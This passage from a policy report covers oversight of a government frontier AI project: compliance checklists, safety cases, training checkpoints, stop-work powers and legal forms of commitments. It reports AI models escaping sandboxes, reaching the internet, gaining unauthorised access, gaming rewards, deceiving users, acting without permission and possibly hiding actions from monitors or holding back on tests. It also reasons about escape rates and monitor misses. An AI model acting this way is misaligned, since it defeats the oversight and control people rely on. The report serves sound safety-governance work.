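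The deduction is defensible because it rewards departments for building in safeguards early, 62 points is a demanding target, and a system with good records and a working appeals process is less dangerous. But it also lets departments drop other safeguards. In this example, the department no longer needs a person to decide each claim or the deputy head to approve the system. An appeal is a poor substitute for a human decision if the claimant is too ill to file one.

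The deduction only changes the level of systems close to a boundary. It moves a system from Level II to Level I if the raw score is roughly 44 to 49 points, from III to II at 86 to 99, and from IV to III at 129 to 149. The last range matters most because, under the 2023 wording, a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, while a Level III system needs approval only from the department's own deputy head. A department could therefore avoid the only outside approval by finding a few more mitigation points.

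A department can earn those points through safeguards that do not address the main danger. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67, or 87%, and receive the full deduction.

The rule for unknown answers is worse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a safeguard that nobody can confirm earns no points, but for risk questions it gives departments a lower risk score when they know less. If the department in the example could not answer questions worth 12 of its 95 risk points, its raw score would drop to 83, or 49%, and the system would reach Level II without any safeguards. A better rule would give unknown risks the highest score until the department finds the answer.

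Canada has some protection against careless or convenient answers. The department must repeat the assessment before the system goes live, to check that the answers match what it built, and must publish the result. But the department assesses itself, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* also finds this weakness in similar tools from Dubai and Ghana.

Readers of the published results also need to know which version of the tool the department used. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* puts a system for managing benefit claims at Level I with 30 raw points. Another of the government's assessments puts a system that helps clear a backlog of claims at Level II with only 27 points. The scale probably changed between versions. On the current scale, both scores would be well within Level I.

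### The UK toolkit

The British toolkit is a set of questions for a project team, covering nine categories of risk, from fairness to security. A frontier project should also ask some of these, such as whether the people responsible for a system have the authority to get the information they need. The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and multiplies the two scores.

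Multiplying likelihood by impact hides differences that matter for dangerous systems. A catastrophic event with a 10% chance of happening scores 10 (2 for likelihood × 5 for impact), the same as a minor problem that is almost certain to happen (5 × 2). The impact scale also stops too early for a frontier project. A financial loss above £1 million or an outage of more than 24 hours is already "catastrophic", so the theft of a frontier model's weights could score no higher for impact than a payments website being down for more than 24 hours. The UK Government tells departments to adapt its examples, and a department running a frontier project would have to extend the scale by several steps.

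The team compares each score with the department's "risk appetite", which ranges from averse to eager. An eager department may take on a project that could bring exceptional benefits even where "the chances of a successful challenge are high" in court. The team can then avoid, limit, transfer or accept the risk. One suggested way to transfer it is to tell users that they rely on the system's outputs at their own risk.

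A team could therefore answer every question honestly, find serious problems and continue. The toolkit describes itself as a "starting point" and is mainly meant to help teams think, so it would be unfair to call this a failure. But a government could not cite a completed copy as evidence that anything had constrained the project.

### Whether agencies comply

M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document the seven practices for every high-impact system. By the same date, they had to stop using any system that did not comply and had no waiver. There does not seem to be a government-wide count of how many systems complied, how many received waivers and how many were stopped.

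The reporting rules make such a count difficult. Agencies must be ready to show their documentation to the budget office, but they do not have to publish it. Each agency reports its waivers separately, and M-25-21 does not require a list of discontinued systems. If an agency reports no waivers, outsiders still cannot tell whether it completed all seven practices.

Agencies' record on earlier AI requirements gives reason for doubt. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University (2022) checked whether agencies had carried out two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. From public sources, they could confirm compliance with fewer than 40% of the requirements. Of the agencies they examined, 88% had not produced a required plan identifying their legal authority over AI. Some agencies may have done the work without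 publishing it, so the true compliance rate was probably higher. But most of the requirements involved writing and publishing documents, which is easier than testing a system or switching it off.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found gaps. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but only five of the 20 had given complete information about each use. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. An incomplete inventory undermines any checklist, because nobody will check a system the agency does not know it has. But both studies came before M-25-21, and agencies have since had more practice and assigned more staff to the task.

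### Complying on paper

An agency can also complete every item on a checklist and still miss the danger. For *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) studied the Canadian directive and a World Economic Forum template called *AI Procurement in a Box*, and spoke to officials who had seen such checklists used in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. They warn that governments want to protect people but also to buy AI cheaply and quickly, and that this pressure may make the procedures "performative and ineffective".

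A Harvard research group was asked to find ways of following the Forum's text while defeating its purpose. Most of the tricks relied on reading a requirement narrowly. For example, a vendor could escape a demand for transparency by claiming that its model was too complex to explain. An expert would know that a much simpler model is often just as accurate, but a purchasing officer might accept the claim.

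Bias testing has a similar weakness. Suppose a model that predicts reoffending is wrong about 20 of every 100 people in each of two groups. It wrongly labels all 20 as dangerous in the first group and as safe in the second. Its accuracy is 80% for both groups, so an official who compares only accuracy will tick the box, even though the errors could send people in the first group to prison and let people in the second go free.

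Zick and colleagues compare these checklists to the ones pilots use, which make a pilot safer but don't enable a passenger to fly the plane. They conclude that governments need far more experts, and that agencies should publish details of training data, performance and monitoring so that outsiders can find what the experts missed. They also question the usual safeguard of having a person make the final decision, because people tend to rely too much on a computer's recommendation. Canada's Level III rule may therefore protect claimants less than it appears to.

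Some AI systems never go through a purchasing checklist. One city used cameras and AI to study parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood, under a contract too small to trigger the full purchasing rules. An agency bought software for managing welfare cases without realising that AI would decide the order in which staff handled them. Brazilian agencies build most of their AI tools themselves, so a purchasing checklist does not apply to those tools. It also would not apply to a frontier project that trained its own models.

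The study is small. Zick and colleagues do not state how many officials they spoke to, and the Harvard group attacked the wording of a template rather than a real purchase. The findings show how people can defeat a checklist but not how often they do.

### Evidence from surgery

Researchers need many similar cases and countable outcomes to find out whether checklists reduce harm. They have studied this in surgery, but not in government AI. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the site of the operation, antibiotics and a sponge count. The team goes through them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room.

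*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made the same comparison after the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly on their checklist use. It used three months of records from before each hospital adopted a checklist and three months from after.

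| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before / after | 3,733 / 3,955 | 109,341 / 106,370 |
| Deaths before / after | 1.5% / 0.8% | 0.71% / 0.65% |
| Complications before / after | 11.0% / 7.0% | 3.86% / 3.82% |

In the eight hospitals, deaths fell by almost half. In Ontario, after adjustment for differences between patients, the changes were small enough that they could have been due to chance. The Ontario data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They rule out an effect as large as the one reported in 2009, but a smaller, useful effect is still possible.

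One explanation is that the 2009 study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement during that year would have looked like an effect of the checklist. The hospitals had chosen to take part, and staff knew researchers were watching. The fall in mortality is also based on few deaths, about 56 before and 32 after.

Another possible explanation is that Ontario had less room to improve. In the richer hospitals of the 2009 study, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could also have been due to chance, and Ontario's rate started below 0.9%.

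The explanation most relevant to governments comes from Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, who argued in an editorial accompanying the study that many Ontario teams did not really use the checklist. Ontario hospitals reported nearly universal use, but they could have reported the same thing whether a team discussed each item or a nurse ticked the boxes afterwards. In the 2009 study, observers saw teams change their behaviour, and the share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps being tracked rose from 34% to 57%.

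A Norwegian trial strengthens the evidence for the 2009 result. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) describes how surgical departments in two hospitals started using the checklist in a random order, with those still waiting serving as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths across both hospitals also fell, but that could have been chance.

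The studies suggest that a checklist can prevent harm when staff are trained to use it and someone observes what they do. They give much less support to a mandate under which institutions report their own compliance, and M-25-21 resembles Ontario's mandate more than the trials. The surgical checklist helped surgeons remember steps they already knew worked, such as giving antibiotics and counting sponges. Nobody knows nearly as well which steps prevent loss of control over a frontier AI model, and a checklist can ensure that a project runs its tests but not that the tests are good.

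### Drafting a checklist for a frontier project

The checklist below is for a frontier project that wants to begin internal deployment of a new model. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Evidence attached | The item fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluation team ran every test in the plan on this version of the model | Test logs, with a digital fingerprint of the weights | A test is missing or used another version |
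| Every result is below its pause threshold | The score for each risk | A score reaches the threshold or the team cannot interpret it |
| An outside team tried to defeat the safeguards | The team's own signed report | It had less than two weeks, or a weakness it found remains open |
| The duty officer can shut the model down | The record of a drill in the past 30 days | The shutdown took more than 30 minutes |
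| Only people who need the weights can reach them | The current access list | The list includes anyone without a recorded reason |
| The signatory has answered the reviewer's objections | The objections and written replies | An objection has no reply |

The checklist has six items so that everyone involved can discuss each one. The evidence for brevity is fairly weak, since none of the surgical studies compared short and long checklists. But if a form has 100 questions, staff are likely to divide it up and fill it in separately, and then nobody considers the whole. A longer list of prompts, like the one in the British toolkit, is more useful earlier, when the team is writing its plan.

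Each item needs evidence that another person can inspect. The US Navy applies a similar rule when it certifies submarines. Ontario relied on hospitals' reports that they had used the checklist, which did not prove that they had. A test log that includes a fingerprint of the model's weights is harder to produce without running the test. Experts should judge the evidence, because an official who cannot tell a good test from one that only looks good will approve both.

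One named person should sign for the whole checklist. M-25-21 rightly has the signatory see the reviewer's objections before signing, but it allows the wrong person to sign. In a frontier project, the signatory should not be responsible for meeting the training schedule or depend for promotion on someone who is. The project should also name a deputy to sign when the signatory is away, so that the signature is not skipped.

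The model stays off if any item fails or if nobody can confirm it. This reverses the Canadian rule for unknown answers. Unlike under Canada's deduction, good marks elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. For example, if the duty officer cannot shut the model down, it stays off even if an outside team's report is excellent.

Some failures will be trivial, such as a drill held 31 days ago when the limit is 30, and staff would be tempted to change the date if the rule had no exceptions. The project needs a waiver process run by someone other than the signatory. Each waiver should list the item, the reason, the person who granted it and the end date. The yearly renewal in M-25-21 is too slow for frontier work, and renewal every 30 days would be safer. If effective compute grows 15-fold in a year, a waiver granted in January could cover a far more capable model by December.

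The project should publish the list of waivers, and say so when there are none. If the details are secret, the full list can go to the board and to the legislators who oversee the project, while the public sees the number of waivers for each item. If the project has waived the outside test of its safeguards for five models in a row, for example, the public can still see that the test is no longer a requirement in practice.

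## Checkpoints, safety cases and the power to stop work

A completed checklist shows that staff ran the tests and secured the weights, but someone still has to judge whether the results make it safe to continue. A frontier project can require that judgement at checkpoints, which are points in a model's development that nobody may pass without permission. To get permission, the technical team presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, when it could otherwise fall on those who worry that the model is dangerous.

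Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies and regulators could use them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument about deploying a system, while the definition in the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* also covers training. A government frontier project needs the broader definition, because it could lose control of a model before deploying it.

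### Four checkpoints

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes four checkpoints. At each one, the technical team would present its case to the board, and work would continue only if a supermajority agreed.

Before pre-training, when a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data, the team has a plan but no model to test. Its safety case must rely on forecasts from smaller models and on evidence that the computers are secure and that staff can stop the run. The forecasts can be wrong, so the board could approve a stated amount of effective compute and vote again before the team exceeds it. Stopping is cheapest at this point. Anthropic delayed pre-training when it decided to slow down in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

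After pre-training, the team has a capable model that it has not yet taught how to behave. The team teaches it this in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. The team must show that the model's abilities match the forecast, that staff can contain it, and that the tasks do not reward cheating.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) illustrates why the tasks matter. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real sets of tasks that let models cheat. To please a grader in simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attack other systems and give advice on making bioweapons. None of the comparison models misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic chose bad tasks on purpose, so the experiment doesn't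 measure the effects of ordinary training. But when Anthropic reviewed its ordinary tasks in April, it found problems in more than 10% of the sets.

Hastings-Woodhouse includes no checkpoint between the start of post-training and internal deployment, although OpenAI's main training pauses of 2026 all happened in that period. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A government could achieve this by making the board's permission expire after, say, 30 days of post-training.

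Before internal deployment, the team must show that staff can monitor and contain the model while it does real work. Long tasks can bring out behaviour that short tests miss. OpenAI has described a model that often kept trying when it hit the limits of its sandbox, and looked for ways to act outside it. Earlier models would have stopped and gone back to the user. The board could, for instance, approve the model for safety research but not for work on the next model. Hastings-Woodhouse would also require an emergency plan, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does before it licenses a commercial reactor.

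The remaining checkpoint applies each time the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power. The team has to show that the earlier argument still holds with the new access. If the board approved a model because it could not reach the internet, the team needs a new argument before connecting it. Engineers may grant far too many small permissions each day for a board to vote on them all, so the plan should list the kinds that need a vote, such as access to the internet, the model's own weights or the system that monitors it.

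A checkpoint can also depend on a model's ability instead of its stage of development. OpenAI's chief executive and its president proposed in late November that companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A single national project would avoid the comparison problem, but better reasoning could still take its models past a dangerous level without a change in perplexity.

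The company proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and current practice mostly leaves decisions with management. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An advisory group "may" review the company's conclusions, and a board committee may oversee them. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary US guidance issued in October, advises developers to start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In a state project, senior leadership may be under the most pressure to finish.

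### A short safety case

Suppose a frontier project wants its researchers to use a new model for writing and testing code. A much shortened safety case might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over 60 days of this use, the model will not copy its weights to a computer outside the project |
| Argument | The sandbox has no route to the internet. If the model finds one anyway, monitors will detect it and the duty officer will stop the model before the copy is complete |
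| Evidence | 3,000 attempts by the model to escape on instruction, all unsuccessful; an outside team's test of the monitors; timed shutdown drills |
| Weakest link | The model may have held back during the attempts, and nobody can distinguish a model that could not escape from one that chose not to |

Even if the model tried its best, the evidence is weaker than it looks. When n attempts produce no escapes, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3,000 attempts therefore support a rate below 1 in 1,000. If the model performs 10,000 tasks a day, that allows up to 10 escapes a day. If the monitors miss 1 escape in 100, one could go unnoticed every ten days, or six in the 60 days. To support an escape rate of one in a million, the team would need about three million attempts. The calculation assumes that the sandbox and the monitors fail independently,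 which may be wrong because a model able to find a new way out may also be able to hide its escape.

Real sandboxes have failed such tests. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, reports that the company had its strongest models attack its own defences. The models escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is a much weaker claim than saying no route exists, though it is probably more honest.

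Another kind of safety case relies on how the team trained the model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge rewards the better argument. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do much better by arguing differently.
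2. In that state, the system makes mistakes in at most a small, known fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument also assumes that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. The last claim limits where the method is useful. A system that makes a million decisions a day and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong makes 100 mistakes a day. That may be tolerable in research, where later experiments can expose a mistake, but not where one mistake could release the weights.

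Today's science cannot support a full safety case for much more advanced models. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions two routes to such a case, a thorough understanding of a model's internals and a formal mathematical proof, but accepts that nobody can yet build one. Anthropic's hypothetical safety cases assume that developers cannot rule out that their model could deliberately underperform on tests and undermine its monitors. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Nuclear regulators can ask for more because engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown from the parts of the reactor. A US reactor design must keep the expected frequency of large core meltdowns below one in 10,000 years.

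Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project that holds to the standard will probably have to pause. If no team can make an adequate case, the board will either block everything or start approving inadequate cases, and the second would ruin the checkpoint for later, more dangerous models. The board can partly avoid this choice by approving narrower claims. A case for letting 20 researchers use a model for two weeks, with no access to the training code, is easier to make than a case for general use.

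### Stopping a run, hour by hour

Between checkpoints, staff need a way to stop work at once. Suppose a technician on a night shift notices that a model in training is probing the network. The following timeline shows how the night could go under Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure. The clock times are invented, since she specifies only about an hour for the initial report and several more hours before the matter reaches the board.

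1. At 02:00, the technician orders a halt. She needs no manager's approval.
2. By 02:05, the duty officer has stopped the run. Senior staff take turns in this post, and whoever holds it stays away from the model so that the model cannot talk them out of stopping it.
3. By 03:00, the technician has sent a written justification to the internal compliance and risk monitoring teams. They can settle the matter or approve a longer pause.
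4. By about 07:00, if they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and to a designated senior official in the executive branch.
5. The board decides whether to extend the pause or let training resume.

Before training resumes, the team presents a safety case to the board. Taken literally, this rule covers even a halt that the reviewers settle within an hour, so it should probably apply only to pauses that reach the board. The rules also need a default for when nobody responds. Hastings-Woodhouse requires senior approval to extend a pause, which suggests that the run would restart if no senior person responded. It would be safer to keep the run paused until a named person signs off on the restart, and to have a reviewer always on call to prevent long accidental pauses.

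The pressure to restart quickly can also lead staff to fix the wrong thing. If they simply train the model to stop the behaviour they noticed, it may learn to hide that behaviour. The October guidance says developers should preserve the weights and the training environment for investigators to examine. A pause need not waste the earlier training, because developers save copies of the model as they go. In February, Anthropic noticed its Mythos Preview model gaming its rewards during training and resumed from a copy saved three days earlier.

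Other dangerous workplaces give junior staff similar powers. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops the line, and airlines train junior crew members to challenge their captains. Many construction and manufacturing firms have "stop-work authority", which lets employees refuse to work in hazardous conditions. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court protected workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, but it gave nobody the right to halt a whole project. A frontier project would therefore have to create that right itself.

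The president would learn of some reasons to stop before the project does, such as a diplomatic crisis with a rival. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let the president order an immediate halt. The duty officer would have to carry out the order on site, because the data centre would be cut off from outside networks for security and couldn't be shut down remotely. A deputy with the same physical access should also be on site in case the officer is unreachable or refuses. Hastings-Woodhouse lets the president stop a run but leaves the decision to resume it to the board. The rules should make this explicit, because a president could otherwise claim that the power to impose a pause includes the power to lift it.

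Monitors should also be able to stop a run, because people are too slow for some emergencies. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the 30-minute rule leaves the pause to staff, while Fortune (2026) describes the same tools as pausing the activity automatically. Only an automatic pause works if everyone on call misses the alert. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, the October guidance adds that developers should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it.

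### Whether an hour's halt is worth the cost

If a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an hour's halt costs $200,000 in idle chips. Suppose it might prevent harm worth $100 billion. The halt pays for itself if the probability p that it prevents the harm is high enough:

p × $100 billion > $200,000, so p > 0.000002, or two in a million.

This probability is lower than the probability that the model is dangerous, because a halt can come too late or reviewers can wrongly lift it. If only one in ten halts of a dangerous model succeeded, the technician would need to think the chance of danger was above 20 in a million. Nobody can judge such small probabilities at two in the morning, so it is better to use the calculation to write a rule in advance. It supports a rule that a worried technician should stop the run without waiting to be sure.

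The result depends on what the project counts as a cost. Suppose its leaders value beating a rival at $1 trillion and believe that each lost hour lowers their chance of winning by one in a million. The hour then costs another $1 million, and the break-even probability rises to 12 in a million. That is still low, but leaders who valued winning more, or thought delay hurt their chances more, could use the same method to reject almost any halt.

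False alarms are a more serious omission. Suppose staff call 500 one-hour halts a year, at a total cost of $100 million, and the chance of a real emergency in any year is 1 in 1,000. If staff respond to every warning and always prevent the harm, the expected benefit is also $100 million. If false alarms lead them to ignore a tenth of the real warnings, the benefit falls to $90 million, which is less than the halts cost. Anthropic had a related problem in 2026. Its automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Overload may have been the cause, since new tasks were arriving faster than staff could vet them.

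A spy, or an employee who opposes the project, could also use halts to slow it down. One person who stopped the run for an hour every day would cost the project $73 million a year and reduce its training time by about 4%. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage. The project could also require anyone calling a second halt on the same grounds to get a colleague's support first.

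Her alternative is a pause request, which the compliance or risk team would have to review quickly while the run continues. If the reviewers reject nine requests in ten, this saves $180,000 per alarm on the figures above. But some emergencies may become irreversible during the review. Let p now be the chance that an alarm is real, and f the share of real emergencies that the review would catch too late. An immediate halt is better when p × f × $100 billion exceeds $180,000. If p is 20 in a million, this means any f above 9%, even if the reviewers never reject a real emergency.

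The choice therefore depends largely on how fast a loss of control could happen. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that some researchers think an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but not thoroughly rebutted, and considers an immediate halt the most cautious policy. A project could also use both methods. Signs that a model is escaping, copying itself or manipulating staff would justify an immediate halt, while doubts about the quality of a training task could lead to a request instead.

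### The Thresher, Challenger and Columbia

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is a strict checkpoint for submarines. The Navy created it in 1963, after USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test that April with 129 people on board. The programme covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface after flooding. For each of these parts, the builder must have records of the material, the work and the inspections. If the records are missing, the Navy treats the part as uncertified, even if it looks sound, and does not clear the submarine for unrestricted diving.

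SUBSAFE also divides authority. The programme manager controls the budget and schedule but can choose only among options that an independent technical authority has accepted, and a separate safety office checks the work. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and training probably helped too. Certification would be harder for a frontier AI project, because naval engineers know how flooding sinks a submarine, while the AI project would have to certify against failures nobody has seen.

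NASA's experience shows how a checkpoint can fail. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for its booster rockets, advised against launching. They feared that freezing weather would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters and let hot gas escape. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the meeting had in effect required them to prove the launch unsafe. They had too little data on cold seals to do so. The officials who gave final approval did not know about the engineers' original advice.

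In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request because nobody had established that the images were necessary. To get the images, the engineers had to prove there was a danger, which they needed the images to do. Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. The accident investigation board found that the engineers had again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

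NASA held formal reviews before its launches, but these checkpoints were not enough. Earlier shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals or after foam strikes, and managers had come to accept both. An AI project could make the same mistake with a model that often breaks small rules without causing harm.

Hastings-Woodhouse's procedure would have helped with Challenger if it covered contractors, since a Thiokol engineer could have stopped the countdown and sent the objection straight to the board. It would have helped less with Columbia, because the shuttle was already in orbit and its engineers needed evidence more than the power to stop work. A frontier project should therefore let technical staff order tests, such as an outside examination of a model that behaves strangely, as well as pauses.

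### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work in 2026, and these cases are the closest evidence of how a frontier project might use the power to stop work.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Who decided to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that its Astra model had critical cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | OpenAI, after it strengthened isolation and monitoring |
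| Anthropic, summer | Three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Briefly for internal evaluations, several weeks for training | Anthropic, after it added a tool that detects escape attempts; some training tasks stayed off |
| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI, after tests and repairs, as The Tribune reports |
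| Anthropic, November | No specific incident | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic, if it is satisfied with its safety progress, as WPXI reports |

These pauses stopped only some of the work. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments.

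OpenAI's written framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Other decisions depended more on management's judgement. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training and tests. Neither company acted inconsistently, but an outsider could not have predicted from a rule which work would stop.

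OpenAI also stopped one model at its last checkpoint. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model deceived users about its actions and went ahead with tasks without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as normal business, because the model would not have been good for users. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a developer would hold back a dangerous model that its customers or its government wanted.

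In their accounts, the companies name no outside body that had to approve a restart. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. The weaknesses do not prove that the restart was unsafe, but if a rule had required the board's consent, OpenAI would have had to answer questions about them before resuming training.

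It is unclear how much these pauses hurt the companies. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Yet Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day he announced the delay. Other news may have moved the share price, but investors evidently did not regard the delay as a disaster.

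Leaders of a state project would have no share price to reassure them and would probably feel pressure to restart as soon as the immediate fault was fixed. Restart conditions are easier to defend if the project writes them before a pause. Anthropic did this in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning. The October guidance suggests restart conditions after an incident, including working monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms. A frontier project could add the board's consent and a successful shutdown drill on the model it wants to restart.

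## Choosing a legal form for each commitment

A checkpoint restrains a project only while its leaders cannot remove it, and that depends partly on the legal form of the rule behind it. Take the promise that there will be no internal deployment until the board accepts the safety case. A government could write it in at least six ways:

| Form | How the promise might read |
|---|---|
| Public statement | "We will not use a new model inside the project until the board has accepted its safety case." |
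| Internal policy | "Staff may not open a new model to users until the head of evaluations has filed the board's written acceptance." |
| Executive order | "The Secretary shall not permit internal deployment of a model before the board accepts its safety case." |
| Contract clause | "The supplier shall switch the model on for project staff only after it receives the board's signed acceptance." |
| Funding condition | "No official may spend money from this Act on internal deployment of a model before the board certifies to Congress that it has accepted the safety case." |
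| Statute | "It is unlawful to begin internal deployment of a model before the board accepts its safety case. The board may ask a court to stop a violation." |

The promise is nearly the same in each legal form, but the consequences of breaking it are very different. The table below describes the usual position in the United States.

| Form | Who can revoke it, and how fast | Who learns of a breach | Who can enforce it, and with what penalty |
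|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | The leader who made it, in a day | Project staff, and the public if someone leaks | Nobody. The leader may suffer embarrassment |
| Internal policy | The project's director, in a day and possibly in secret | Staff and internal auditors | The director, who can discipline staff but will rarely punish herself |
| Executive order | The president, in a day | Staff, and any official who must receive reports | The president, by dismissing people. Courts usually cannot |
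| Contract clause | Both parties by agreement, or the government alone by ending the contract, in days or months | The supplier, if it can see how officials use the model | The supplier, by withdrawing service or suing, usually for money |
| Funding condition | Congress and the president. Many conditions lapse after a year anyway | Auditors and the committees that control spending | Congress, by cutting money, and prosecutors if an official knowingly overspent |
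| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. This usually takes months or years | Whoever the statute entitles to reports | A court, if someone has the right to sue. It can order a halt, and the statute can add fines or prison |

The forms lower in the table are harder to revoke, but breaches of them are not necessarily easier to detect. A statute that only forbids early deployment gives outsiders no more means of detecting a breach than a press release would. The internal policy, the contract clause and the funding condition therefore each require a document from the board, so that a missing document is evidence of a breach.

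A project will need several legal forms. The rule that the board must consent belongs in a statute, because leaders will most want to drop it when a test goes badly. The thresholds and test methods belong in an internal policy, because some will turn out to be wrong and Congress might take a year to correct a number. The statute can require the project to give notice before it changes the policy.

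### Public statements and internal policies

The White House accord of September 2026 is a public statement signed by President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. CityNews describes it as voluntary and largely concerned with measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, while Trump encouraged "self-policing". A company that dismissed its outside auditor would break its promise, but the accord imposes no legal duty to keep it. The accord may still have some effect, because a signatory that withdrew would have to explain itself to customers and legislators. A government that makes a similar promise about its own project has less to fear from customers, and the president, who would object if a company broke its promise, would be responsible if the government did.

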